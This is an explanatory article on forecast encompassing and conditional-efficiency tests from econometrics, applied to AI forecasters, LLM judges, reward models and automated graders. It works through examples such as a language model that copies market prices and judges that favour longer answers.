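# Encompassing tests: do AI forecasters, judges and graders add information beyond simple baselines?

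## Accuracy and added information are different things

An encompassing test checks statistically whether one prediction contains useful information that another lacks. Economists developed such tests, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, to compare forecasts of output and inflation. The same check works on AI systems that predict or evaluate something, such as language models that forecast elections or pick the better of two answers, and programs that mark essays. In each case people already have a simple predictor of the same thing, called the baseline, such as a market price or the length of the essay. The practical question is whether the AI is worth using in addition to the baseline.

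A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 80 cents serves as a public estimate that the event has an 80% chance. An AI that reads this price and reports 80% is exactly as accurate as the market, and one that strays from the price by a point or so is almost as accurate. Since markets are hard to beat, such an AI may rank very well, but it adds no information for anyone who can see the price.

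*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, examines GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that led the other language models on the market questions of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The prompts included the market's forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with that forecast, matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and typically differed from it by half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues write that copying works but "reveals little about underlying capabilities".

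Another AI might score poorly because it never sees the price and misses most of what traders know. But if it has read one document that they overlooked, a trader would still pay for its forecasts. A small calculation shows how both can be true, and it requires a way to score probabilities.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

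The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 nats if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores −0.69 either way. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. Someone who says 99% and is wrong takes a Brier penalty of 0.98, and saying 99.9% instead hardly raises it, because the penalty cannot exceed 1. The same change lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, and the log score has no lower limit.

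### A worse forecaster worth having

Suppose a bill's chance of passing depends on a head count of members, which traders know, and a clause in a committee document, which only the AI has read. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to raise or lower the chance. Starting from 50%, the head count moves it by 30 percentage points and the clause by 10.

| Head count | Clause | Actual chance | Market price | AI that copies the price | AI that read the document |
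|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 90% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| good | bad | 70% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| bad | good | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| bad | bad | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Over many such bills, the market and the copier both average a Brier score of 0.16. The AI that read the document averages 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Yet adding that AI's forecast to the market price and subtracting 50 points gives the actual chance in every row. This combined forecast lowers the Brier score to 0.15 and raises the average log score from the market's −0.500 to −0.468. Mixing the copier's forecast with the price cannot bring the Brier score below 0.16.

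The score depends on how the price and the document-reader's forecast are combined. A plain average scores 0.175, which is worse than the price alone, because averaging pulls every forecast toward 50%.

A regression on past cases finds a good way to combine the forecasts, even if nobody knows what the traders or the AI had read. It predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the forecasts, using the weights that give the smallest squared error. When the sum includes two forecasts, the weight on each depends only on the information it adds to the other.

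One can do this by hand with the table. In the top two rows, where the price is 80%, the bill passes 90% of the time when the document-reader forecasts 60% and 70% of the time when it forecasts 40%, so its forecast adds some information to the price. When the document-reader forecasts 60%, the bill passes 90% of the time if the price is 80% and 30% of the time if the price is 20%, so the price adds a lot of information to the forecast. The copier always forecasts 80% when the price is 80%, so there are no differing forecasts to compare at that price.

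Fair (2018) points out in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* that an economic model's forecast with larger errors than its rival may "still contain useful independent information", and that comparing error sizes cannot reveal it.

### Two questions and four answers

Someone who already has a baseline therefore needs to know whether an AI adds information to it and whether the AI discards information that the baseline contains. Added information is the improvement in predicting the outcome when the AI's output is added to a model that already includes the baseline. Discarded information is what the baseline still contributes once the AI's output is in the model. Economists say that a forecast encompasses a rival when the rival has nothing to add to it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a language-model forecasting system, examines whether the market price still helps where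 the system beats the market, and whether one can ignore the system where it loses.

| | The baseline still helps once the AI is in | The baseline no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI adds to the baseline** | Combine them | Use the AI alone |
| **The AI adds nothing** | Use the baseline alone | Redundant: use either, so take the cheaper |

Ranking forecasts by accuracy can hide the benefit of combining them. On 1,610 forecasts about events from a busy prediction market, the system in *AIA Forecaster* had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price had 0.111, so the price is the better choice for a user who can use only one. The best mixture of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and scored 0.106 on questions held out from the fitting.

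Fair's economic data include a case where the model forecasts can be used alone and a case where the baseline can. The models were DSGE models, which are theory-based models of a whole economy, and the baseline was a forecast built only from past values of the series. For real GDP, the models' forecasts contained essentially all the information in the baseline and more. For the GDP deflator, a measure of the price level, two of the four sets of model forecasts added nothing to the baseline, while the baseline added information to them, even though the same models had done well on GDP. Whether a forecaster adds information therefore depends on the target and the baseline.

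In *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, Fair and Shiller (1988) compared two commercial firms' forecasts of American output and found them too similar to tell from the regression which one contributed the predictive information. When redundancy is complete, so that two forecasts are perfectly correlated, no amount of data can separate their weights.

Two forecasts can fall in the redundant cell because neither contains any information, so a user should check that at least one of them beats a constant guess. They can also easily fall there when few questions have resolved, because a real contribution is then hard to distinguish from zero.

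A system that copies the market price exactly belongs in the redundant cell, but one that copies it inexactly belongs in "use the baseline alone", because its departures from the price are only noise. For example, *AIA Forecaster* says that the best language-model system in an earlier ForecastBench study "would perform better if it simply output the market price". With the price in its prompt, that system scored 0.109, worse than the price's own 0.096 on the same questions.

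### Forecasts, judgments, rewards and grades

The target for a forecast is what happened. The natural baseline is a market price where there is one, and otherwise a crowd's average forecast or a base rate, meaning how often events of that kind occur. Some fields have stronger baselines. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) examines whether a language model that reads market notices adds information beyond a good numerical model. It also compares the language model with simple rules, because each notice states its type and effective date in fixed fields that a few lines of code can read.

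An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. It is cheaper and faster than human raters, and it is usually meant to match their judgments of the same answers. The baselines here are surface features, which can be measured without understanding the content: position, formatting, word choice and above all length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied judges of medical answers and found that, on one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The study compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list.

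The longer answers may have been better, and human raters may like them too, which is why length makes a good baseline. If people tend to prefer the longer answer, a program that counts words will often agree with them, so a judge has to do better than that program to be worth using.

A reward model learns from human choices between answers to score new answers numerically. Its target is human choices it has not seen, and its baselines are the same as the judge's. It differs from the judge in that developers mostly use its score to train another model. If the score favors longer answers, that model will tend to write longer answers.

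An automated grader, which may or may not use a language model, marks essays or answers against a standard. It is meant to give the mark a trained human would. Essay length and the writer's average past mark are obvious baselines.

Of these four outputs, only forecasts are checked against a target that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Human ratings vary, and Bavaresco (2025) found that how well language models match them depends on the property being evaluated, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a model wrote the text. So a judge that adds information about the ratings may not add any about quality. For example, if hurried raters reward confident prose, a judge that also rewards it can predict their ratings better than a length baseline can.

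### What leaderboards and agreement rates leave open

Public rankings of AI forecasters report accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. The firm has an interest in the matter, but its objection is sound because an accuracy ranking cannot distinguish between the two.

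The same holds where people are still ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who already has the professionals' forecasts can't tell from this gap whether the bots' forecasts would improve them.

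One proposal is to mark on the leaderboard the score that a pure copier would get. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated this score for ForecastBench in August 2026 and found 204 of 273 entries at or below it. The line is a useful warning, but it answers neither of the two questions. The AI that read the committee document would score far below the line and still be useful. An entry above it might add no new information and only correct a known bias in market prices.

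Which measure matters depends on what the user already has. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) recommends publishing two columns. One shows accuracy, for people who want the best single probability to act on, and the other shows contribution beyond the market price, for people whose forecasts already include that price.

The usual headline figure for judges is how often they agree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the word counter would have agreed with those preferences and whether length still explains the disagreements.

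*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about computer code, did look at the disagreements. Its panels of people and of language models reached the same verdict on 88.2% of comparisons between systems. The models gave lower scores than the people at every length, but the gap tended to be smaller for longer answers. The models' score minus the people's score had a correlation of 0.179 with length. This effect explains only about 3% of the variation in that difference, but anyone could correct for it by counting words, and the 88.2% agreement rate does not reveal it.

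Sometimes a simple baseline accounts for nearly all of a judge's accuracy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time, but a rule that always picked the more informative-looking answer, without looking at the image, would have been right 68% of the time on the same set. When the researchers rebalanced the set so that this rule would be right only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

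## Forecast encompassing: the regression and its two directions

Forecast A encompasses forecast B if adding B to the best combination containing A does not reduce the expected error. B's coefficient, called its combination weight, is then zero in a regression of past outcomes on both forecasts. A's weight in the same regression tests whether B encompasses A, so a single regression can test both whether an AI forecast adds information to a baseline and whether it discards information the baseline contains.

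Economists use three versions of this regression. The three usually agree for forecasts from well-fitted economic models, but they can disagree for AI outputs, and one of them can wrongly indicate that a noisy copy of the market price has lost no information.

### How economists came to the test

In the early 1970s economists were forecasting with large systems of equations, and some doubted that these did better than extrapolating each series from its own past. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) examined one such system and argued that simple extrapolation forecast output well. In 1973 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold proposed a stricter standard. *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) recounts that they thought beating an extrapolation was too easy a test for a large model, because its builders could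 use outside knowledge that an extrapolation cannot. They also required that the extrapolation add no information to the model's forecast. They called a forecast that meets this standard conditionally efficient.

Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, adapted encompassing to forecasts as a way to test large models against data. Their test regresses one forecast's errors on the rival forecast. If the rival predicts the errors, it contains information that the first forecast missed. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, instead regressed the actual values on both forecasts and estimated both weights.

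*Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) found that the usual significance test for such a regression is unreliable when the forecast errors are not normally distributed, and proposed alternatives that avoid this problem. This matters for yes-or-no events, where errors are never normal. A forecast of 80%, for example, is always off by either 20 or 80 percentage points. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) extended the tests to probabilities and compared the three versions.

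### The three regressions

Here y is the outcome, f₁ and f₂ are the two forecasts, α is a constant and ε is what remains unexplained. The labels come from Clements and Harvey.

| | Regression | Restriction | f₁ encompasses f₂ if | f₂ encompasses f₁ if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE(1) | y = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + ε | none | β₂ = 0 | β₁ = 0 in the same fit |
| FE(2) | y = α + (1 − β₂)f₁ + β₂f₂ + ε | weights sum to one | β₂ = 0 | β₂ = 1 in the same fit |
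| FE(3) | y = α + f₁ + β₂f₂ + ε | f₁ has a weight of one | β₂ = 0 | β₂ = 0 after swapping f₁ and f₂ and fitting again |

Subtracting f₁ from both sides of FE(3) gives Chong and Hendry's test with a constant added, a regression of the error y − f₁ on the rival forecast f₂. Doing the same to FE(2) gives a regression of that error on f₂ − f₁, the difference between the forecasts.

The regression's constant keeps a rival forecast from getting weight merely because it offsets a bias. Clements retells an early example with forecasts of an output index for 1950 to 1965. The sum of squared errors was 84.4 for an exponential trend and 263.3 for a straight line, yet giving the straight line a weight of 0.16 in a combined forecast lowered the sum to 78.8. The exponential trend was too high on average and the straight line too low, so their errors partly canceled. Correcting each trend for its own past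 errors lowered the exponential trend's sum to 77.0, and no combination of the corrected trends with a positive weight on the straight line did better.

To test β₂ in FE(1), Clements and Harvey regress y on f₁ and f₂ on f₁, then multiply the two residuals for each question. If f₂ adds information, it tends to be higher than f₁ would predict on the questions where the outcome is too, so the products average above zero. When the questions are independent, their recommended statistic for squared error reduces to an ordinary t-test of whether that average is zero. The standard error has to account for any dependence between questions, such as when forecasts of the same series overlap.

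Their first application compares two warning signs of American recessions, the gap between long and short interest rates and rises in the price of oil. They fitted a model to each and obtained recession probabilities for the 80 quarters from 1980 to 1999. Adding the interest-rate forecasts to the oil forecasts significantly reduced the squared error (p = 0.026), but adding the oil forecasts to the interest-rate forecasts did not (p = 0.111). So the interest-rate forecasts encompass the oil forecasts but not vice versa, although oil had some predictive power on its own.

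Clements and Harvey also tested forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities that American output will fall. For the next quarter, the survey average added information to the forecasts of four of five individuals, while only one of the five added information to the average. A year ahead, a model that used only interest rates encompassed the survey average, but the average did not encompass the model. The individual forecasts and the average encompassed each other a year ahead. Clements and Harvey take this as a sign that they contained similar information, but with 63 to 100 forecasts per person, the test could easily have missed a modest contribution.

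Testing FE(3) in both directions takes two regressions. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* runs both on 112 artificial observations. The better forecast predicts the worse one's errors (coefficient 0.83, p = 0.001), but the worse forecast does not predict the better one's errors (coefficient 0.01, p = 0.45). FE(1) gives the same result with one regression, which puts a weight of 0.85 on the better forecast and 0.01 on the worse.

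### A copier and an independent forecaster

A small example shows how the three versions can give different results. Let the outcome be y = x₁ + x₂ + e, where the three parts are independent and have mean zero and variances of 1, 0.5 and 1. The baseline is x₁. A forecaster can predict x₂, but only from information the baseline lacks, and nobody can predict e. The baseline's error is x₂ + e, so its mean squared error is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

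The first AI is a noisy copier that forecasts x₁ + u, where u is random noise with a variance of 0.25. Its mean squared error is 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The second AI has no information about x₁ and forecasts x₂. Its error is x₁ + e, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.0. An accuracy ranking would put the copier above the independent forecaster.

FE(1) reverses that order. The copier gets a weight of 0 when combined with the baseline, because u is unrelated to the outcome, and the combined error stays at 1.5. The independent forecaster gets a weight of 1. The combination is then x₁ + x₂, and its error is 1.0, the lowest any forecast can reach.

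| Forecast added | Weight in FE(1) | Weight in FE(2) | Weight in FE(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, added to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline, added to the copier | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent forecaster, added to the baseline | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Baseline, added to the independent forecaster | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

FE(2) gives the independent forecaster only a third of the weight, because any weight it receives must be taken from the baseline. The combination is ⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂, which leaves an error of ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂ + e and a mean squared error of 0.11 + 0.22 + 1 = 1.33. The test would still detect the contribution with enough data, but this combination achieves only a third of the available improvement.

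FE(3) gives the wrong answer for the copier. The copier's error is x₂ + e − u, which does not contain x₁, so the baseline cannot predict it and gets a weight of 0. By this test, the copier encompasses the baseline. Yet replacing the copier's forecast with the baseline would cut the error from 1.75 to 1.5. FE(3) cannot detect this improvement because it requires taking weight off the copier, and the test fixes that weight at one. An analyst who relied on FE(3) would call the two forecasts redundant and might keep whichever cost less.

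FE(2) also cannot show that both forecasts are useless. Fair and Shiller pointed out in their 1988 paper that if both forecasts are pure noise, both weights should be zero, which is impossible when the weights must sum to one. Two independent random number generators with equal variance would each get a weight of one half. Each would seem to add information to the other, because the average of the two is less noisy than either alone.

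### When the three agree

The disagreements have a common cause. Write V for variance and C for covariance. With unlimited data, the weight on f₂ is zero under these conditions:

- FE(1): V(f₁)·C(y, f₂) = C(f₁, f₂)·C(y, f₁)
- FE(2): V(f₁) − C(y, f₁) + C(y, f₂) − C(f₁, f₂) = 0
- FE(3): C(y, f₂) = C(f₁, f₂)

If C(y, f₁) = V(f₁), a regression of the outcome on f₁ alone has a slope of one, so when the forecast rises by ten points the outcome rises by ten points on average. Substituting V(f₁) for C(y, f₁) turns the first two conditions into the third. The three versions then give the same answer on whether f₁ encompasses f₂, though nonzero weights can still differ in size. The baseline x₁ has a slope of one, and all three regressions show that the copier adds nothing to it. The copier's slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the regressions give different answers on whether the baseline adds anything to the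 copier.

A linear model fitted by least squares has this slope on data like those used to fit it, because fitting removes any correlation between its errors and inputs. Clements and Harvey found by simulation that this is also very nearly true of models that forecast probabilities. Even when a model left out a variable that affected the outcome, all three weights were zero to two decimal places whenever the FE(1) weight was.

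They then simulated forecasters who use their information badly. The outcome depends on two variables, but the forecaster sees only one and reacts to it as strongly as if the other were known, so the resulting probabilities are too extreme. A rival forecast depends on a third variable, which is correlated with the first but has no effect of its own, so the correct weight on the rival is zero. FE(1) gives the rival zero weight and shrinks the first forecast with a weight of 0.87. FE(2) can shrink the first forecast only by mixing in the rival, so it gives the rival a weight of 0.06. FE(3) cannot shrink the first forecast directly, so it subtracts some of the correlated rival, with a weight of −0.06.

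These small weights produce many false findings. The table gives the share of simulated datasets in which a one-sided test of squared error at the 5% level indicated that the second forecast added information. The second forecast added information only in the last two rows, so the share in the first two should be 5%.

| | FE(1) | FE(2) | FE(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, 500 forecasts, too extreme | 5.5% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
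| False positives, 500 forecasts, too extreme and too low on average | 5.4% | 32.9% | 0.4% |
| Contributions found, 100 forecasts, fitted models | 62.5% | 49.7% | 57.6% |
| Contributions found, 100 forecasts, not fitted to outcomes | 62.2% | 68.4% | 38.2% |

More data makes FE(2) worse, because the false weight remains and the test estimates it more precisely. FE(3) rarely gives a false positive here, but it misses many real contributions from forecasts not fitted to outcomes. FE(2) finds slightly more contributions than FE(1) in the last row, but its positive results are weaker evidence when the forecasts may be too extreme. FE(2) also gave about 14% false positives for well-specified models fitted to half as many past observations as there were forecasts to test, while FE(1) stayed close to 5%.

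FE(1) still needs a fair number of questions. For the fitted models in the third row, it detected the contribution 25% of the time with 25 forecasts, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. The version based on the log score gave false positives 11% of the time with 25 forecasts, so the squared-error version is safer when few questions have resolved.

*Conditional vs. Unconditional Efficiency in Beta Forecasting*, by Lee and Newbold (1982), shows how forcing the weights to sum to one can increase the error of a combined forecast. A share's beta measures how strongly its price moves with the whole market. Lee and Newbold forecast the betas of 250 firms for the 1970s, once from their betas in the 1960s and once from their accounts. The forecasts from past betas had a mean squared error of 0.0893, and those from accounts had 0.0677. Combining them with free weights of 0.37 and 0.40 reduced the error to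 0.0545, while weights forced to sum to one reduced it only to 0.0566. The free weights sum to well under one because the original forecasts were too spread out. When Lee and Newbold used past betas that had first been pulled toward the average, the restriction raised the error only from 0.0530 to 0.0534.

### Why AI outputs call for free weights

A language model's probability for an election comes from a model trained mostly to predict text and then to give answers that people rate well, not from a regression fitted to past elections. It can also change with the wording of the prompt. When the forecast rises by ten points, the event therefore need not become ten points more frequent. The slope is below one if the model states 95% where 80% would be right, and above one if it hedges toward 50%. Random departures from a market price also lower the slope, as they do for the copier. AI forecasts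 therefore resemble Clements and Harvey's case of badly used information more than their case of fitted models.

A judge may score answers from 1 to 10, and a reward model's scores have no natural unit. If the target is a human rating from 1 to 5, it makes no sense to fix the weight on the judge's score at one. Doubling every score changes the results of FE(2) and FE(3), but in FE(1) it only halves the weight on the score and leaves the fit and the test unchanged.

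When the restrictions hold, a regression with fewer free weights can detect smaller contributions, which is the main argument for imposing them. In the simulations this gain was small or absent. The restrictions are more plausible when developers have recalibrated an AI's probabilities on past outcomes, as some do. FE(1) is still the safer default, because the recalibration may not carry over to a new mix of questions, and even when it does, FE(1) loses little power.

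Free weights can be negative, and a negative weight does not mean that a forecast is bad. Fair and Shiller found negative weights on two commercial forecasts when they added them to a survey of economists taken later in the quarter. They suggest an explanation with an example in which X₁ is the best early forecast and X₂ is the news that arrives afterward. If only a third of the economists surveyed use the news, the survey average is X₁ + ⅓X₂. The best forecast is X₁ + X₂, which equals three times the survey average minus twice the early forecast. The early forecast is useful despite its weight of −2 because it shows how much of the survey average is old information.

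Suppose an AI sees a market price, reads a new document and moves its forecast only a third as far from the price as the document warrants. The regression would show the same pattern, with a weight of 3 on the AI and −2 on the price. Clements and Harvey's tests check only for positive weights, so they would miss the price's contribution. A two-sided test is better for AI outputs because adjusting too little from the baseline is a realistic fault and is easy to correct once detected.

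### Log-odds for probabilities

FE(1) uses probabilities directly. Fitting it by least squares minimizes the Brier score of the combination, and fitting it by maximum likelihood maximizes the log score. Clements and Harvey found that the two methods gave nearly the same weights with unlimited data. In a finite sample they can lead to different conclusions, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

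A weighted sum of probabilities can leave the range from 0 to 1, however. In the earlier example of the bill and the committee document, the best combination was the market price plus the document-reader's forecast minus 50 points. If the price were 97% and the reader said 60%, this would give 107%. The logit version avoids the problem by working with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. The regression becomes

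ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β₁ ln(f₁/(1 − f₁)) + β₂ ln(f₂/(1 − f₂)),

where P is the combined probability that the event happens. The null hypothesis that f₁ encompasses f₂ is again β₂ = 0, and β₁ = 0 tests the other direction. Clements and Harvey themselves keep to weighted sums of probabilities. They credit the use of logit regression for combining such forecasts to Kamstra and Kennedy in 1998, who offered it as a simple method and did not claim that it was optimal.

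Both versions recover the actual chances exactly for the four rows of the bill example. The weighted sum gives the price and the reader a weight of 1 each, while the logit version gives them 1.10 and 1.66, with a constant of zero, so weights from the two versions are not comparable. FE(2) would give the reader a weight of 0.1 and lower the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.159, although 0.150 was achievable. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst must first change it, for example to 1% or 99%. A judge's score from 1 to 10 is not a probability and can enter the logit regression without conversion.

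### A forecast with more information encompasses one with less

In one case, theory shows that one forecast encompasses another without the need for a regression. Let I be a body of information, and let f₁ = E[y | I] be the conditional mean, the average outcome given everything in I. Then f₁ encompasses any forecast f₂ made from only part of I.

The proof starts from the error e₁ = y − f₁. By the definition of a conditional mean, e₁ averages zero whatever the information in I turns out to be, so nothing computed from I can predict it. Now take any combination g of f₁ and f₂, whether a weighted sum or something more complicated. Its error is

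y − g = e₁ + (f₁ − g).

Both f₁ and g come from I, so their difference cannot predict e₁, and the cross term vanishes when the error is squared and averaged:

E[(y − g)²] = E[e₁²] + E[(f₁ − g)²].

The second term is never negative and is zero only when g equals f₁, so no combination can beat f₁ alone. FE(1) gives f₁ a weight of one and f₂ a weight of zero, provided the two are not perfectly collinear. In the other direction, f₁ adds information to f₂ unless f₂ already captures every change the extra information makes to the forecast.

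The same argument applies to market prices. Traders can read public forecasts before they bet, so if the price equals the average outcome given everything they know, it should encompass every forecast published before the price was set. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, applies this reasoning to bets on the next day's high temperature in seven American cities, and derives that the market's squared error should be no larger than that of any public forecast. An hour after trading opened, the market's root mean squared error was 2.44°F, against 2.70°F for the best single public forecast.

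Crosier also combined six public forecasts, with weights fitted only on earlier days. The market's lead fell from about 10% over the best single forecast to 3% over the combination, so public information that no single forecast contained probably accounts for much of the larger lead. The remaining lead does not establish that the market encompasses the public forecasts, because a forecast with lower error can still lack useful information. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the baseline had the lower error, but the independent forecaster should still receive a weight of one. A test of whether the market encompasses the public forecasts would regress the temperature on the market's forecast and the public ones together.

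If the price is efficient, an AI that reads only public documents should get a weight of zero. If it gets a positive weight, either the traders missed something in those documents or the price differs from the average outcome given what the traders know, perhaps because bettors overpay for long shots. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, although the AI would be useful in both cases.

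Real forecasters only estimate the conditional mean, and Fair and Shiller (1987), in *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation*, worked out how the estimation error changes the weights. Suppose f₁ is the conditional mean plus unrelated estimation noise with variance v², and let s² be the variance of the part of the conditional mean that the baseline cannot explain. Then the weight on f₁ falls from 1 to s²/(s² + v²), and the baseline gets some weight even though f₁ already used it.

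In the earlier example, suppose a third AI uses both x₁ and x₂ but adds noise with a variance of 0.5. Its mean squared error is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as the baseline's. Here s² and v² are both 0.5, so the AI and the baseline each get a weight of one half, and their combination has a mean squared error of 1.25. The baseline reduces the error even though the AI took full account of it, because the baseline contains x₁ without the noise. A positive weight on a market price therefore doesn't prove that the AI failed to use the price, since the AI may have used it and added noise.

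The theorem also explains why the AI must forecast before the outcome is known. If the information in I includes the outcome, the conditional mean is the outcome itself, and it encompasses every other forecast. Fair and Shiller guarded against a similar problem in 1988 by using only forecasts made without later data, since a model with enough parameters can fit the past perfectly and would get a weight of one without any skill. A language model whose training text reports the result of an election has the same advantage, so its large weight in the regression would reflect look-ahead bias and would not show how well it will forecast the next election.

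## Conditional efficiency: can the AI's errors be predicted from what was already known?

Granger and Newbold define conditional efficiency relative to one rival forecast, and FE(1) tests for it. More broadly, a forecast is conditionally efficient if combining it with other information known at the time, such as last month's inflation or the forecaster's own earlier forecast, would not reduce its expected error. If such information predicts the error, the forecaster either missed it or gave it the wrong weight.

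The broad version can find faults in a forecast even when there is no rival to compare it with. But nobody can test a forecast against everything that was known, so passing shows efficiency only with respect to the variables tested.

### Three ways to look for predictable errors

In 1969 Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed regressing the outcome on the forecast:

y = α + βf + ε

The test checks jointly whether α is zero and β is one, as they are when the forecast needs no correction. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the test for monthly inflation expectations, with standard errors that allow for errors that persist from month to month. A slope β below one means that the forecasts move too much, although the paper interprets it as underreaction.

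This regression cannot detect information that the forecaster ignored, because the forecast is its only predictor. A second regression tests whether a known variable z predicts the error:

y − f = a + bz + u

Here b should be zero. Like FE(3), however, this version fixes the weight on the forecast at one, so it cannot detect that the baseline would improve on the noisy copier. Putting the forecast itself on the right-hand side as well solves the problem:

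y − f = a + bz + cf + u

For the copier, b is now 1 and c is −1, which amounts to replacing its forecast with the baseline. If a forecast is efficient, a, b and c are all zero.

William Nordhaus's 1987 test uses revisions, the changes a forecaster makes over time to a forecast of the same event. A forecaster who can tell today that tomorrow's forecast will be higher should raise today's. Revisions should therefore be unpredictable, and a regression of each revision on the previous one should have a slope of zero. A positive slope means that the forecaster takes in news too slowly, while a negative slope means that the forecaster overreacts at first and then corrects. Researchers can run the test before the events resolve because it doesn't use outcomes. A common variant does use them, regressing the final error on the latest revision.

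Predictable errors can be corrected. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) cites two earlier examples. Arai added revisions to the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression to correct published forecasts, and Xie and Hsu used Nordhaus's regression to correct the Taiwanese government's forecasts of GDP growth.

### How a calibrated forecast can be inefficient

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and so on for every other probability. In the earlier bill example, the AI that read the committee document is calibrated. Of the bills it gives a 60% chance, half have a 90% chance of passing and half have a 30% chance, so 60% of them pass. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression would give an intercept of zero and a slope of one, but anyone who knows the head count can still predict the AI's errors.

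| AI's forecast | Head count | Actual chance | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | good | 90% | +30 |
| 60% | bad | 30% | −30 |
| 40% | good | 70% | +30 |
| 40% | bad | 10% | −30 |

Regressing the AI's error on the market price gives a slope of one, because both are 60 points higher when the head count is good. Calibration only requires the errors to average zero at each stated probability, which a forecaster can achieve by repeating the base rate every time.

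Nordhaus's test would miss this fault, because the AI never learns the head count and so never revises its forecast. The test can detect when a forecaster reacts too slowly or too strongly to information. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, hear the head count on Monday and reach the right forecast on Tuesday, which is 80% if the count is good and 20% if it is bad. The table shows their forecasts when the count is good. When it is bad, each forecast is 100% minus the one shown.

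| | Monday's forecast | Tuesday's forecast | Mincer–Zarnowitz slope on Monday | Tuesday's revision per point of Monday's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Too slow | 65% | 80% | 2 | +1 |
| Too strong | 95% | 80% | 0.67 | −0.33 |

All these tests concern the direction of an error. The size of an error can be predictable even when the forecast is sound. A correct forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and a correct forecast of 95% has one of 0.05, but neither needs changing. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four recent models on questions from prediction markets. For each question, they found the ten most similar past events and checked whether the model remembered the results. Misremembering all ten results rather than none was associated with a forecast loss 0.20 higher. That could help a user decide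 how far to trust a forecast, but not whether to raise or lower it. For markets still open, the researchers had to measure loss as distance from the market price, which is not the same as error.

### Language models extrapolate from numbers in the prompt

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, studied 1,283 contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. They gave GPT-4o the same stocks' returns for the previous 12 weeks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank them. Then they regressed both GPT-4o's ranks and the actual results on the past returns.

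GPT-4o ranked recent winners high. It gave the latest week's return more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. Actual returns tended to reverse, so recent winners did somewhat worse, and GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to actual returns. Chen and colleagues call this overextrapolation and don't discuss efficiency, but their two regressions, one for the forecast and one for the outcome, together amount to an efficiency test. When both regressions use the same predictors and the same scale, subtracting the forecast's coefficients from the outcome's gives the coefficients for the error. When all variables were ranks, the coefficient on recent performance was positive for the forecast and negative for the outcome, so past performance predicts the error.

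In that version, past ranks explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's ranks. A formula using past returns could therefore nearly reproduce its answers, and reversing the formula's sign would give better forecasts.

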